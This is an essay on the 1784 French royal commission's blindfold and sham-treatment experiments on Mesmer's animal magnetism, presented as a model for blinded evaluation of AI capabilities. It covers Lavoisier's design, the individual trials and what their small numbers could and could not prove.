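# The 1784 blindfold tests of mesmerism as a model for blinded evaluation of AI capabilities

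## Mesmer's claim and the commission that tested it

In March 1784 Louis XVI appointed a commission to examine animal magnetism, a method of healing that the German physician Franz Anton Mesmer had brought to Paris six years earlier. Mesmer claimed that an invisible fluid fills the universe and that a trained person can direct it through the bodies of the sick. The commissioners, who included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, blindfolded patients. They pretended to treat some and had others treated without their knowledge. The patients reacted when they believed they were being treated, whether or not they were. In a 2016 article for the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of treatment trials, I. M. L. Donaldson of the University of Edinburgh describes these as the first known experiments to compare two treatments blind.

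The design bears on artificial intelligence because claims about AI systems often rest on the impressions of people who know what they are judging. A user tries a newly released model and finds it cleverer than the old one. An editor who knows that a machine wrote a story finds it flat. Either may be right, but each judgment mixes the quality of the work with the judge's belief about its source, and examining the work more closely will not separate the two. The commissioners had the same problem with convulsing patients, and their procedure dealt with it. Each part of that procedure has to be checked separately to see whether it still works when people grade a machine's output.

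### The fluid and the tub

Mesmer took his medical degree in Vienna in 1766 with a thesis on the influence of the heavens on the human body. In 1774 he began to treat patients with magnets, then gave them up and worked mainly with his hands because he had decided that a more general force was at work. Vienna's scientific establishment denounced him, and he arrived in France in February 1778, according to the Franklin Papers' *Mesmer, Franz Anton (1734-1815)*.

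The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism's *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners* (the title of the 1785 English translation) begins by setting out Mesmer's theory, largely in his own words. According to the theory, a fluid links the stars, the earth and living things, and it acts on the body by entering the nerves. It passes between bodies, living or not, across considerable distances. Mirrors reflect it and sound carries it. An operator can store, concentrate and move it. It cures nervous diseases directly and other diseases indirectly, and it lets the physician know with certainty the cause of even the most complicated illness.

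According to this theory, the human body has poles like a magnet. *Lavoisier's unpublished writings on Animal Magnetism* (2016), translated by Donaldson, includes a description of the technique. The right side is the south pole and the left side is the north, so the magnetiser sits facing the patient, knees against knees, to bring opposite poles together. He rests his hands below the patient's ribs for seven or eight minutes, moves them to the stomach, liver and spleen, and then draws his fingers downward from the head, a little over a centimetre from the body. He can use a short iron rod instead of his finger.

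Some of these claims could be tested. Charles Deslon, a Paris physician and Mesmer's best-known pupil, taught that magnetism passes through solid bodies, so one person could magnetise another through a closed door if the subject was very sensitive and the two had already made contact by touch or at least by a look. Trees were also said to hold the fluid. The English translator of the commission's report retells a story in which Mesmer magnetised a tree in the gardens of the prince de Soubise and three ladies of the party fainted soon afterwards. If the fluid worked through a door or from a tree, the patient would not need to see the magnetiser.

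Mesmer's theory also allowed for exceptions that could explain failures. He held that people differ in how readily they take up the fluid, and that a few have a nature so opposed to it that their presence cancels its effect on those nearby. The physician Thouret, who published a critical study of magnetism in 1784, suspected that its supporters had invented such exceptions to account for their failures.

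The commissioners first watched Deslon's public sessions. A round, lidded oak tub, about 12 to 18 inches deep, stood in the middle of a large room. Bent iron rods came up through holes in the lid, and each patient held one against the part that hurt. A cord around their bodies joined the patients together, and they sometimes also linked thumbs to form a chain. Someone played a piano in the corner, since sound was supposed to spread the fluid. The magnetisers walked about with their own iron rods, pointed, stared, and pressed their hands on patients' abdomens, sometimes for hours. The commissioners tested the tub with an electrometer and an iron needle and found it neither electrical nor magnetic.

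Some patients felt nothing. Others coughed, spat, sweated or had slight pains, and a third group went into convulsions, with shrieks, tears, hiccups and uncontrollable laughter. The commissioners saw fits that lasted more than three hours. The first fit usually came after an hour or two, and the rest followed quickly. Most of those affected were women. Mesmer's followers called the fit a "crisis" and thought it healing, like the turning point of a fever. The commissioners disliked the word but used it for any convulsive, drowsy or lethargic state that magnetising brought on.

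The commission never doubted that something was happening. Patients who seemed deeply drowsy woke at the magnetiser's voice or glance, and the commissioners conceded that an extraordinary influence was acting on them. They disputed the cause, though, and decided early on that the public room was unsuitable for investigating it, because too much happened there at once for anyone to observe any one thing well.

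### Why the matter reached the king

Magnetism had by then become a fashion and a business. On 8 September 1784, the American diplomat John Adams wrote to Benjamin Waterhouse that Mesmer had turned the heads of a multitude of people. He teased Waterhouse, who taught medicine at Harvard, that Mesmer's universal cure would do away with his professorship. Lavoisier made the same point seriously in his draft summary of the commission's report, writing that if anyone could cure anyone simply by practising magnetism, the state would have to close the medical schools and throw out the accumulated books. The court, the city and the doctors had split into parties, so the government had to guard against both easy belief and hasty disbelief.

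Less lofty motives probably also played a part. Laukaityte (2018), in *Mesmerising Science*, credits worried Parisian physicians with persuading the king to act, and suggests that they did so partly because they were losing patients to the magnetisers. The Royal Society of Medicine, a body of physicians charged with examining new remedies, complained in July 1784 that magnetisers were selling a treatment without the examination that French law required. The modern editors of Adams's papers add that the authorities saw Mesmer as a threat to Enlightenment rationalism and national dignity. Four of the commission's nine members belonged to the profession whose income was at stake, so the commission was not disinterested. This is one reason why the way it ran the tests matters more than the eminence of those who signed the report.

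### The commissioners, Mesmer and Deslon

On 12 March the king named four physicians from the Paris Faculty of Medicine: Borie, Sallin, d'Arcet and Guillotin. The physicians asked for colleagues from the Royal Academy of Sciences, and the king added five: Franklin, then the United States' envoy to France and famous for his work on electricity; Lavoisier; the astronomer Jean Sylvain Bailly; the physicist Jean-Baptiste Le Roy; and the geographer Gabriel de Bory. Borie died soon after the work began, and another physician, Majault, replaced him. A second commission, from the Royal Society of Medicine, investigated separately and reached much the same verdict within days of the first.

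Mesmer refused to take part in the commission's inquiry. In 1780 he had proposed a trial of his method against ordinary medical treatment, and he published the proposal the next year. But he absolutely refused, as Donaldson puts it, to allow any test of whether animal magnetism existed, which was the question the commissioners planned to address first.

Deslon, who had by then broken with Mesmer and opened his own practice, agreed to cooperate. On 9 May the commissioners and the head of the Paris police met at his house to hear a memoir whose thesis was that there is one nature, one disease and one remedy. Deslon taught the commissioners where the poles lay and how to touch a patient. He also promised to prove that magnetism existed, share what he knew of it, and show that it cured disease. He wanted cures to be the main evidence, but the commissioners overruled him.

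As a result, the commission never examined Mesmer's own practice. In letters to the *Journal de Paris* and to Franklin, which he had printed in August 1784 as *Lettres de M. Mesmer, a messieurs les auteurs du Journal de Paris*, Mesmer complained that the commissions had judged magnetism by the work of a man whose practice he rejected. He also petitioned the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, for a new inquiry. His complaint has some force if the question is one of skill, but much less if it is whether the fluid exists, because Deslon accepted all of Mesmer's principles and the commissioners had seen him produce the same convulsions that had made Mesmer famous.

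### Whose test it was

People often call the 1784 experiments Franklin's test, and the group that ran them the Franklin commission. The habit began at once, when the English translator put Franklin's name in the title and Adams described the commissioners as having Franklin "at their Head". In his draft summary, Lavoisier listed the celebrated name at the front among the things that made the commission command respect. Franklin was 78 and unwell. According to an older account quoted by the American Philosophical Society, he was too ill to witness his colleagues' tests elsewhere, but experiments also took place at his house in Passy, then a village outside Paris, and he signed the report.

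The best evidence suggests that Lavoisier designed the tests. His papers include an undated "Plan of Experiments" in his own hand, preceded by several pages of reasoning that he said had suggested the plan "to me". He starts from the rule that nobody should admit a new principle to explain facts that known principles already explain. Imagination was known to cause convulsions in sensitive people, so there would be reason to believe in the fluid only if it had effects that imagination could not produce. Lavoisier wrote that the only way to find out was to magnetise people without their knowledge and to persuade other people that they were being magnetised when they were not. The first procedure isolates the effect of magnetism and the second isolates the effect of imagination.

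Donaldson argues that Lavoisier wrote the plan before the tests at Passy, rather than as a record of them, because it differs from the commission's report. The plan includes a trial with a pool of magnetised water that the report does not describe, and it lacks the trial with a magnetised tree that the report made famous. Lavoisier also wanted a commissioner to feel the patient's pulse during the pretended treatment. The commissioners deliberately avoided this on the day, in case someone objected that the touch had passed on the fluid, which looks like a later change to an existing plan.

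On Thursday 17 June 1784, Bailly wrote to Franklin that he would come to Passy at about ten on Saturday morning to inform him of the plan for the experiments and to prepare everything in front of him. The French phrase for "inform" here, *faire part*, is used for giving news. Donaldson concludes that Franklin probably did not know the details two days beforehand and so is very unlikely to have drawn up the plan. On this reading, he was mainly the host and an eminent witness.

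The case for Lavoisier is good but circumstantial. No record survives of what the commissioners said to one another, nobody knows who thought of the tree, and Donaldson stops short of naming Lavoisier as sole author. Bailly's letter concerns the arrangements for one day, so Franklin may have argued for the principle earlier. He certainly understood it. The James Lind Library's article on Franklin quotes his 1757 letter about paralysed patients he had treated with electric shocks. Some improved for a while, and Franklin wondered whether the cause was the exercise of travelling to his house every day, or the spirits that came from "the Hope of Success". The article does not make clear how much of the 1784 studies he designed, if any.

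### The vocabulary of a blind test

The commissioners had no technical terms for most of what they did. The modern ones are these:

- Blinding means keeping someone in a test from knowing which condition applies. That person may be the subject, the operator, the grader who judges the result or the analyst who counts it up. A blindfold that hides whether the magnetiser is in the room is the literal case.
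- In a single-blind test only one party, usually the subject, lacks this knowledge. The 1784 tests were of this kind: the patients did not know who was being magnetised, and the commissioners did. Lavoisier's plan even told the one commissioner who was allowed to speak to slant his questions, so as to strengthen the patient's false belief.
- In a double-blind test the people who run or judge the trial do not know either. A doctor hands out numbered bottles, for instance, while a third person keeps the list of which ones hold the drug.
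- A sham is a pretended treatment that lacks the ingredient under test. In 1800 the English physician John Haygarth reported a test of metal "tractors", rods then on sale as a magnetic cure for rheumatism, in which he used copies made of wood.
- A placebo is a sham that someone gives as if it were the real thing. Haygarth advised anyone repeating his trial to apply the wooden rods with due solemnity and to tell the patient about the wonderful cures; without that, he warned, the trial would not succeed as well.
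- An expectation effect is a change in behaviour, feeling or judgement that comes from what a person believes is happening. Franklin's paralysed patients, if hope was what moved their limbs, showed one.
- The comparator is whatever the treatment is measured against. In the trial that Mesmer offered in 1780 it was ordinary medicine; in the trials that the commission ran it was a pretence of magnetism.
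- The outcome is the result that the testers record and compare between conditions. The commission's main outcome was the crisis, which anyone in the room could see.

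## The experiments, one by one

The commissioners numbered sixteen experiments in the margins of their report and grouped them by the point each one settled, not by date. Open trials came first, then, roughly, trials with a blindfold, pretended treatments and treatment in secret.

Before running any experiments, the commissioners had to decide what would count as an effect. Some magnetisers claimed to see the fluid leave their fingertips, or to smell it, so Deslon held a finger and an iron rod under several commissioners' noses. They smelled sweat and warm iron. Deslon agreed that he could demonstrate the fluid only through changes in living bodies. The commissioners had rejected cures as evidence because sick people often recover unaided. They described a young woman with two painful lumps in her breast, whose surgeon had recommended a proprietary water. Before she had taken any remedy,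 she had a violent coughing fit at the opera, and the lumps disappeared within hours. The commissioners remarked that if she had taken the water, people would have credited it with the cure. In a note translated in *Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism* (Donaldson, 2014), Lavoisier estimated that a proof based on cures might take several lifetimes. The commissioners therefore looked for immediate effects: heat, pain, drowsiness and, above all, the crisis.

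### Trials in the open

The commissioners first tried the treatment on themselves. Deslon gave them a separate room and tub at his house. Once a week they sat for two and a half hours with an iron rod against the left side, below the ribs, and a cord around them, joining thumbs from time to time. Deslon or one of his pupils magnetised them, spending longest on those who seemed most likely to respond. They had agreed not to watch their own sensations too closely, since anyone who attends to his body for long enough will find a small pain or a patch of warmth somewhere. None of the eight felt anything he attributed to the fluid. One had a stomach ache that lasted into the next day, but a magnetiser had pressed hard on the spot. They then tried three days in a row, with the same result.

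These were mostly healthy men, so Deslon next magnetised seven poor patients at Franklin's house in Passy. Four felt nothing: an asthmatic widow, a woman with a swollen thigh, a six-year-old boy named Claude Renard who had diseased knees, and a nine-year-old girl, Geneviève Leroux, who suffered from convulsions. The other three felt something. François Grenet, who had a tumour on his right eye and could hardly see with it, felt pain only in the left one. Dame Charpentier, whom a cow had thrown against a log two years earlier, complained of headache and breathlessness, and her head and shoulders jerked as the finger moved up and down in front of her. Joseph Ennuyé had milder sensations of the same kind.

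Four patients from polite society then joined the commissioners at the private tub. One man thought his bad knee grew slightly warm when the finger passed it. A lady with a nervous complaint nearly fell asleep several times, and felt irritable and low after an hour and nineteen minutes of unbroken treatment. The other two felt nothing. Deslon also spent half an hour on a commissioner who had a migraine and cold feet, and brought his own foot close to warm them. The commissioner's feet stayed cold until he sat by a fire. At Passy, Deslon magnetised Franklin, two of his relations, his secretary and an American officer who had a fever that day. None noticed any effect.

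By the commissioners' count, five of fourteen sick people felt something. They did not list the fourteen, but the eleven patients, the commissioner with the migraine, the feverish officer and a convalescent relation of Franklin's would add up to that number. The count leaves out some patients who came to Passy with Deslon and reacted there as they did at his public sessions. Five in fourteen is therefore the rate for people new to magnetism, and is little evidence of how Deslon's regulars responded.

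The commissioners blamed the warm knee on too much attention and the sleepiness on sitting still for so long. That left the sensations of three people, all of them poor, to explain. The commissioners' explanation was insightful but also snobbish. An ignorant person, they wrote, comes with some ceremony before a large company that includes doctors, expects wonders from a new treatment, is paid for his trouble, and thinks he will please everyone by feeling something. Little Claude, whom they judged bright and truthful, had felt nothing. Neither had Geneviève, whom they thought too simple to know she ought to feel anything, nor had those who came to the tub as sceptics.

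This made belief a plausible cause, but the sceptics and the believers also differed in rank, health and schooling, any of which might have mattered. To test whether belief was the cause, the commissioners had to change what a person believed while keeping everything else about that person the same.

### The blindfold

Their opportunity came from a physician named Jumelin, who had worked out a method from hearsay, without lessons from Mesmer or Deslon. He thought the fluid was body heat and flowed from whoever had more to whoever had less. He used the finger, the rod and the hands as Deslon did but paid no attention to poles. He magnetised eight men and two women, who felt nothing. His eleventh subject, a woman who worked as a doctor's porter, felt heat in her forehead when he pointed at it. When he passed his fingertips in front of her face, she felt something like a flame moving about.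 She also felt heat in her stomach and then her back as he treated each.

The commissioners proposed to cover her eyes. Jumelin again treated her stomach and then her back, but she reported heat in her head and pain in both eyes and her left ear. They took the bandage off, he laid his hands below her ribs, and she again felt heat there. A few minutes later she fainted. The commissioners blamed the hot weather and the strain, and thought that tight clothing or the pressure of his hands might have contributed.

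When she had recovered, they blindfolded her again, moved Jumelin away, asked for silence and let her think he had begun. She felt the same heat and pains as before, and also heat in her back and loins. After a quarter of an hour, they signalled to Jumelin to actually treat her stomach, and then her back. She felt nothing in either place. Her headache stayed, and the heat in her back and loins went away. She had believed all along that he was treating her, so her belief stayed the same when the real treatment began. If the fluid had added anything, her sensations should have grown stronger.

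The next day, Jumelin repeated the trials on a man with his eyes covered and a woman with hers open. The commissioners noticed that asking about a part of the body prompted the subject to feel something there. A five-year-old child, treated afterwards, felt only the warmth from his playing.

The commissioners decided to keep the leading questions and use them. They would blindfold people, mostly leave them untreated, and word the questions to suggest the answers. They argued that an untreated person's only correct answer is that he feels nothing, and that a treated person should answer from the sensation rather than the wording. They added that it did not matter whether Jumelin's method was good, because at this stage they were testing the imagination and not the magnetism.

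For these trials, and all the later ones that needed a blindfold, the commissioners used a specially made one. It had two cups of elastic gum, a natural rubber, which were filled with eiderdown and fitted over the eyes. Each cup sat inside a round cloth cover, and the two covers were joined in front and tied behind the head with strings. The gap between them left room for the nose, so the wearer could breathe freely, and no light came through the blindfold, or over or under it.

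Jumelin's servant wore it first. Believing that someone was magnetising him, he felt warm almost all over, had movements in his belly, grew heavy-headed and seemed about to fall asleep. The commissioners then ran a short series with the iron rod:

- They uncovered his eyes and held the rod to his forehead. He felt pricking.
- They covered his eyes and held the rod there again. He felt nothing.
- They took the rod away and asked whether he felt nothing in his forehead. He felt something moving back and forth across it.

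Education did not protect subjects from imagining effects. One blindfolded man with particular knowledge of medicine believed for ten minutes that he was being treated when he was not, and felt a heat in his loins that he compared to a stove's. When someone did treat him, he often felt nothing. The commissioners who were physicians tested many more people, sometimes arranging the poles according to the rules and sometimes against them, and found that the arrangement made no difference. They did not report how many people they tested, so readers have to take this part of the evidence on trust.

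A test on a twenty-year-old woman compared more conditions. Jumelin had told the commissioners that he had once made her unable to speak by magnetizing her, and they tried to repeat this at his house. They first covered her eyes and pretended to treat her. She felt some effects but went on talking. They then treated her for real while she was still blindfolded, with no more success. When they uncovered her eyes, the effects grew stronger, with a heavy head and a stuffiness at the top of the nose, but she could still speak. She then said that the hand in front of her forehead should be level with her nose, where it had been the first time. The operator moved it, and within three quarters of a minute she could not speak. For a minute she strained visibly to form words and produced only low sounds. The real treatment had added nothing to the pretended one, and she lost her speech only after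 she could see the operator repeat a gesture she remembered.

The commissioners also collected an account from Sigault, a Paris physician who had pretended to be Mesmer's pupil. He made a woman faint and vomit her dinner, rid an artist of a headache on the Pont Royal, and relieved a hatter's apprentice for two hours. These stories are weaker evidence than the commission's own trials. Sigault used gestures much like a magnetiser's, so a believer could reply that he had magnetised people without meaning to. That objection does not apply to the commission's trials in which nobody made any gesture.

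### Pretended treatment: the trees, the door and the cups

So far nobody had convulsed. The commissioners admitted that heat and drowsiness were much milder than the effects they had seen around the tub, and they set out to test whether imagination alone could produce a crisis.

The commissioners set out to test the magnetisers' claim that a magnetised tree could make people faint. Deslon agreed that the experiment should work if the subject was very sensitive, so they let him choose the subject. That way, he could not blame a failure on a poor choice. He brought a boy of about twelve to Passy. The boy waited in the house with a companion who stayed with him throughout, while Deslon went alone into Franklin's orchard and magnetised an apricot tree that stood well apart from the others.

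The commissioners wanted Deslon to leave at that point, but he said the trial might fail unless he pointed his cane and his gaze at the tree to strengthen its effect. They put him as far away as they could and stood between him and the boy. They then led the boy out blindfolded and had him embrace four unmagnetised trees in turn, each for the two minutes Deslon had prescribed.

| Tree | Distance from the magnetised tree | What happened |
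|---|---|---|
| First | 27 feet (8.8 m) | After a minute he said that he was sweating in large drops. He coughed, spat and had a slight headache. |
| Second | 36 feet (11.7 m) | He felt dazed, and his head still hurt. |
| Third | 38 feet (12.3 m) | The daze and the headache grew much worse. He said that he thought he was getting near the magnetised tree. |
| Fourth | 24 feet (7.8 m) | He fainted and his limbs stiffened. They carried him to a patch of grass, where Deslon brought him round. |

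The distances are in Paris feet, which Donaldson converts to 32.484 centimetres each. His translation puts the fourth tree at forty-eight feet, but the French original has twenty-four. That means the boy collapsed at the tree nearest to the magnetised one, which a defender of the fluid might cite as evidence. But distance explains the rest of the series badly. The boy got steadily worse as he moved from twenty-seven feet to thirty-eight, and the first tree was only three feet farther away than the fourth. His symptoms followed the number of trees he had embraced, as they would if he expected the next one to be magnetised.

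Deslon offered another explanation, that all trees naturally contain some magnetism and his presence had reinforced it. The commissioners answered that in that case no sensitive person could walk in a garden without risking convulsions. They added that the boy had sat opposite Deslon in the coach on the way to Passy and felt nothing. They also pointed out that the crisis was more useful than no reaction would have been, because if the boy had felt nothing even at the magnetised tree, Deslon could have said that the boy was not sensitive enough that day. They recorded no trial at the magnetised tree.

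The date of the tree trial is uncertain. The James Lind Library article on Lavoisier's plan puts it on Saturday 19 June 1784, the same day as the trial of two women at Passy. Lavoisier's summary puts it a few days before the women's trial. Bailly's letter of 17 June mentions a young man who had already been through an experiment. If he was the boy in the tree trial, Lavoisier's order may be right.

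For the trial of the women, the commissioners asked Deslon to bring the most sensitive of his poor patients. He brought two, and while he was magnetising Franklin and others in another room, the commissioners put the women in separate rooms.

Dame P. had films over her eyes but could see a little, so she wore the blindfold. Three commissioners stayed with her, one to ask questions, one to take notes and one to play Deslon. In Lavoisier's summary, which Donaldson also translates, the impostor came in imitating Deslon's walk. The others spoke to him as if he were Deslon and asked him to begin, and then all three sat still. After three minutes she began to shudder. Then she felt pain in the back of her head and in her arms, and a creeping feeling in her hands. She stiffened, struck her hands together, got up from her chair and stamped. Two commissioners in the next room heard the stamping and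 clapping through the closed door.

Those two were with Mademoiselle B., who suffered from a nervous disorder. They left her eyes uncovered, sat her facing a closed door and told her that Deslon was on the other side, magnetising her. Within about a minute she was shuddering. After another minute her teeth were chattering and she felt hot all over. In the third minute she fell into a full crisis. She breathed fast, twisted her arms behind her back, bent forward and trembled from head to foot. Her teeth chattered loudly enough for people outdoors to hear, and she bit her hand, leaving marks.

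Both women said their crises were stronger at Deslon's public sessions. The commissioners accepted this and attributed it to the sight of other people convulsing.

Dame P. later went to Lavoisier's house at the Arsenal in Paris for a trial with china cups ("basons" in the 1785 translation). Deslon magnetised one cup in a set, and the theory implied that a sensitive patient should react only to that cup. According to Lavoisier's summary, there were twelve cups, and the commissioners could identify the treated one by a secret mark. Dame P. had a crisis in the antechamber before she had seen anybody, because she knew she was about to meet Deslon. When she had calmed down, the commissioners showed her several untreated cups. The second disturbed her, and at the fourth she had a complete crisis.

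The commissioners saw a weakness in this evidence, since the antechamber crisis might just have been starting up again by itself. The next incident persuaded them. The woman asked for a drink, and they gave it to her in the cup that Deslon had magnetised. She drank quietly and said that she felt much better.

### Treatment in secret

The pretended treatments proved that belief was enough to cause a crisis. They did not rule out that magnetism could also cause one by itself, and the commissioners expected its supporters to point this out. The remaining trials therefore had to apply the treatment to people without their knowledge.

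Dame P.'s drink was one such trial, more or less by accident. In a more deliberate one that followed, someone held the magnetised cup behind her head for twelve minutes while Majault, one of the physicians, examined the films on her eyes. She did not notice, and the commissioners thought she had never been calmer. According to Lavoisier's summary, they also went back to the blindfolded patients at Jumelin's house once their symptoms had completely passed, magnetised them without telling them, and got no effect.

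The main trial used Mademoiselle B. again. The commissioners replaced the door between two rooms with a wooden frame covered with a double layer of paper. Mademoiselle B. was a seamstress, and they sent for her on the pretext that a lady just up from the country had linen for her to sew. The lady was in the room with a commissioner who took notes and, Lavoisier adds, sat at a table pretending to catalogue books. The only free chair stood in the doorway, with its back to the paper.

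On the other side was a physician on the commission who had already produced effects in other patients. He magnetised her through the paper for thirty minutes from a foot and a half away (about half a metre), following Deslon's rules, with opposite poles facing each other. Deslon had said that the fluid passes through paper. Mademoiselle B. chatted cheerfully throughout and, when asked about her health, said she was very well, whereas at Passy she had been in crisis by the third minute with nobody treating her.

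The commissioners realised that she might have been less sensitive that day. So as soon as the thirty minutes were over, the same physician went into her room and asked whether he might magnetise her, and she readily agreed. He kept to the same distance and gestured with his finger and the iron rod without touching her, since a touch might have explained any difference. He deliberately changed one thing, setting like poles against each other. By the rules he had learned from Deslon, this should have had no effect.

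After three minutes she felt unwell and short of breath. She then developed hiccups, chattering teeth, a tight throat and a severe headache. She fidgeted in her chair, tapped her foot rapidly, and twisted her arms behind her back as she had done at Passy. The crisis was complete within twelve minutes.

Reversing the poles was a clever addition, but it left room for an objection. According to an outline of Deslon's teaching among Lavoisier's papers, translated by Donaldson, a person with very great magnetic power can also pass the fluid between like poles. A defender could have claimed that the physician had such power, but would then have had to explain why the physician had achieved nothing in half an hour with the poles the right way round.

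The physician ended the crisis the same way he had begun it. He announced that it was time to finish and held up his two forefingers in a cross. According to the theory, this still magnetised her in the same direction as before, but her heat and headache eased at once. He then told her that the discomfort was about to leave each part of her body in turn, and it left her throat, then her chest, then her stomach and arms. This took three minutes.

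### How the commissioners kept the secret

The trials were useful only if the subjects could not find out what was really happening, and most of the arrangements were meant to prevent this. Under Lavoisier's plan, one commissioner would question the patient while the others stayed silent. Deslon also had to stay silent, even if he came in and found a patient in convulsions and apparently unconscious. A second commissioner would write down the questions, the answers and the circumstances. The patients would wait in separate rooms under watch, and each commissioner would carry a written summary of his own duties so that nobody had to ask what came next.

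Silence also helped the deception, because if the real Deslon worked without speaking, an impostor could stay silent without giving himself away. The plan was for the impostor to make a little noise as he came in and for the questioner to murmur an occasional remark to him. At Passy the commissioners followed the main points of the plan. They asked for silence, and one man questioned, another wrote and a third impersonated Deslon.

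The commissioners never touched the two women at Passy, even to take a pulse, so that Deslon could not say the fluid had passed by contact. They held each cup as Deslon had instructed, so that the holder would not magnetise the patient himself.

In the orchard, Deslon could have signalled to the boy, since he knew which tree he had treated and had reason to want the boy to find it. The blindfold, the distance, the row of commissioners and the companion in the house all guarded against this. The commissioners wrote that such precautions were indispensable and that nobody had a right to take offence at them.

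### Treatment and belief

The results fit a two-by-two table. The rows record whether anyone applied the treatment, and the columns record whether the subject believed it was being applied.

| | Believing | Not believing |
|---|---|---|
| **Treated** | Deslon's patients at the public tub: many crises, usually after an hour or two. Mademoiselle B., openly and with the poles reversed: symptoms at 3 minutes, full crisis within 12. | Mademoiselle B., through the paper: nothing in 30 minutes. Dame P., with the magnetised cup behind her head: nothing in 12 minutes. |
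| **Not treated** | The boy in the orchard: crisis at the fourth tree. Dame P., blindfolded: symptoms at 3 minutes, then a crisis. Mademoiselle B., facing the door: crisis in the third minute. Dame P., with untreated cups: crisis at the fourth. | Never formally run. |

Within each row, the treatment is the same and only the belief changes. Mademoiselle B., treated by the same operator in one afternoon, was calm when she did not believe she was being treated and had convulsions when she did. Among subjects who believed they were being treated, crises occurred both with and without treatment. Mademoiselle B. is the most informative subject because she appears in three of the four cells, so differences between people cannot explain her results.

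The reversed poles make her place in the top row slightly questionable. A strict follower of Deslon would say that the physician had not really treated her, and would move her open trial to the row below. That would not strengthen the case for the fluid, since it would add another crisis that occurred without treatment.

The experiments left out the condition in which nobody treats the subject and the subject doesn't think anybody is doing so. It would have shown how often these patients convulsed for reasons unrelated to magnetism, which was worth checking because Deslon had picked them for their sensitivity. It would have been easy to run, since Mademoiselle B. could have sat in the same chair for another half hour with nobody behind the paper.

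The commissioners did come across something like it by accident. While Dame P. was waiting alone at Lavoisier's house, people who knew nothing of magnetism went up to her and her convulsions began again. When told that nobody was magnetising her, she replied that she would not be in such a state if they were doing nothing to her. She was untreated and had been told so, but she did not believe it, so she counts among the patients who believed they were being magnetised. Lavoisier's plan had relied on patients accepting this kind of assurance. In one planned trial, the commissioners would tell a blindfolded patient that the experiment was over, ask the patient to sit still for another quarter of an hour for comparison, and have Deslon magnetise the patient during that time. The commissioners' report describes no such trial.

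Mademoiselle B.'s half hour at the paper screen partly makes up for the gap. She had no crisis even with a magnetiser at work behind her, so she is unlikely to have had one with the next room empty. This inference fails only if the fluid was holding back a crisis that would otherwise have come, and Deslon could hardly argue that, because he used the fluid to bring crises on.

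## What the experiments proved and what they left open

The commissioners' main result was that imagination without magnetism produces convulsions, while magnetism without imagination produces nothing. They tested each claim in a separate set of trials. If they had shown only the first, the magnetisers could reasonably have replied that magnetism could produce convulsions too.

### From the trials to the verdict

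The boy in the orchard, Dame P. and Mademoiselle B. all had crises when nobody was treating them, so belief was enough to produce the effect that Deslon had offered as evidence of the fluid. But magnetism might also have caused crises by itself.

The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism first answered that objection with Lavoisier's rule against admitting new causes without need. The commissioners wrote that the magnetisers had to find an effect that imagination could not produce. That argument only establishes who has the burden of proof. The commissioners thought facts would persuade more people than reasoning, and the secret treatments provided them. Neither Mademoiselle B. nor Dame P. had a crisis when treated without her knowledge. The women had crises only when they believed they were being magnetised, so the fluid was not needed to explain them.

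This argument does not rule out the possibility that the fluid is real but works only on people who expect it to. Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, a botanist and physician on the second commission, reported in *Rapport de l'un des commissaires chargés par le Roi* (1784) that some magnetisers held a similar view, that imagination works together with the fluid. If the fluid does depend on expectation, secret treatment should fail, so the failure of secret treatment proves little.

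To test this version, one would compare believers who get the treatment with believers who do not. The commission had a little evidence of that kind. Jumelin's blindfolded subject felt less once he began to treat her. Mademoiselle B. was in full crisis by the third minute when nobody was behind the door, but took up to twelve minutes when a physician was treating her from in front. Neither case suggests that treatment added anything to the effect of belief. But the commissioners did not set out to measure the difference, and two women are little evidence.

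The report also states its verdict more strongly in one place, where it declares that the fluid "has no existence", than in its conclusion, where it calls the fluid's existence "absolutely destitute of proof". The trials support the weaker wording, because they cannot rule out a fluid with no detectable effects. Such a fluid would, however, have no medical use.

The commissioners attributed the crises in the public room to imagination, touch and imitation rather than to the fluid, but they had tested only imagination. For touch they relied on anatomy, arguing that a hand pressed below the ribs irritates the colon and stomach, which in turn convulse the diaphragm. For imitation they cited examples such as a first communion at the church of Saint-Roch in 1780, where one girl had convulsions and fifty or sixty others followed within half an hour. Separating the girls for three weeks ended the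 outbreak. Imitation is a plausible cause, but the commissioners never compared a patient treated alone with the same patient treated in a crowd.

### Why so few trials were enough

The report describes only three secret treatments of people known to have crises, and two of the three were on Dame P. A modern drug trial may need hundreds of patients. The commission could manage with so few tests because the magnetisers' theory predicted that everyone who stopped under a magnetised tree would feel something, and Deslon had chosen the most sensitive subjects himself.

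How strongly three failures count against Deslon depends on how much he claimed. Suppose he had claimed only that magnetism works nine times in ten on a susceptible patient. Three failures in a row would then have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. (The true probability would be higher, because Dame P.'s two trials took place on the same day and one bad day could have spoiled both.) If he had claimed success only half the time, the probability would be 1 in 8, and he could have blamed bad luck.

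If he had claimed only that magnetism raises the share of patients who have a crisis from 30% to 40%, three trials would have been far too few to test the claim. With the error rates that medical researchers usually accept, a test would need about 350 patients in each group.

A small experiment can refute a strong claim without being able to establish it. If the boy had embraced five trees, one of them magnetised, and had reacted only at that one, the result would have been poor evidence for the fluid, because a boy who felt nothing and picked a tree at random would do as well 1 time in 5. Ten correct choices between a treated tree and an untreated one would be much better evidence, since a guesser gets all ten right with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If Mademoiselle B. had gone into convulsions behind the paper, the commissioners should have repeated the trial many times before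 believing in the fluid.

A failure counts this heavily only if it has no other good explanation, so the commissioners took care to address objections about sensitivity and distance. Mesmer's theory allowed for exceptions, such as people whose presence cancels the fluid, and a believer can always explain a failure by appealing to one of them. But each appeal weakens the claim from "it works on any susceptible person" to "it works on some of them, some of the time", and a magnetiser would need a large trial to demonstrate the weaker claim.

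### Cures or crises

Deslon had wanted the commission to count cures. The commissioners argued that sick people can recover unaided. Besides the young woman at the opera, they cited a very poor woman in the Gros-Caillou district of Paris who caught a malignant fever in 1779. She refused all help, lay on her straw and asked only that someone keep the vessel beside her filled with water. She recovered completely. The cure that magnetism's supporters cited most was that of a baron whom ordinary medicine had failed to help, and the commissioners asked why nature might not have cured him too. If magnetism did nothing, a count of cures would still credit it with every patient who recovered naturally.

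The commissioners could cite Mesmer himself on this point. When a member of the Academy of Sciences suggested cures as proof, Mesmer replied that nobody can demonstrate that the physician or the medicine causes a patient's recovery.

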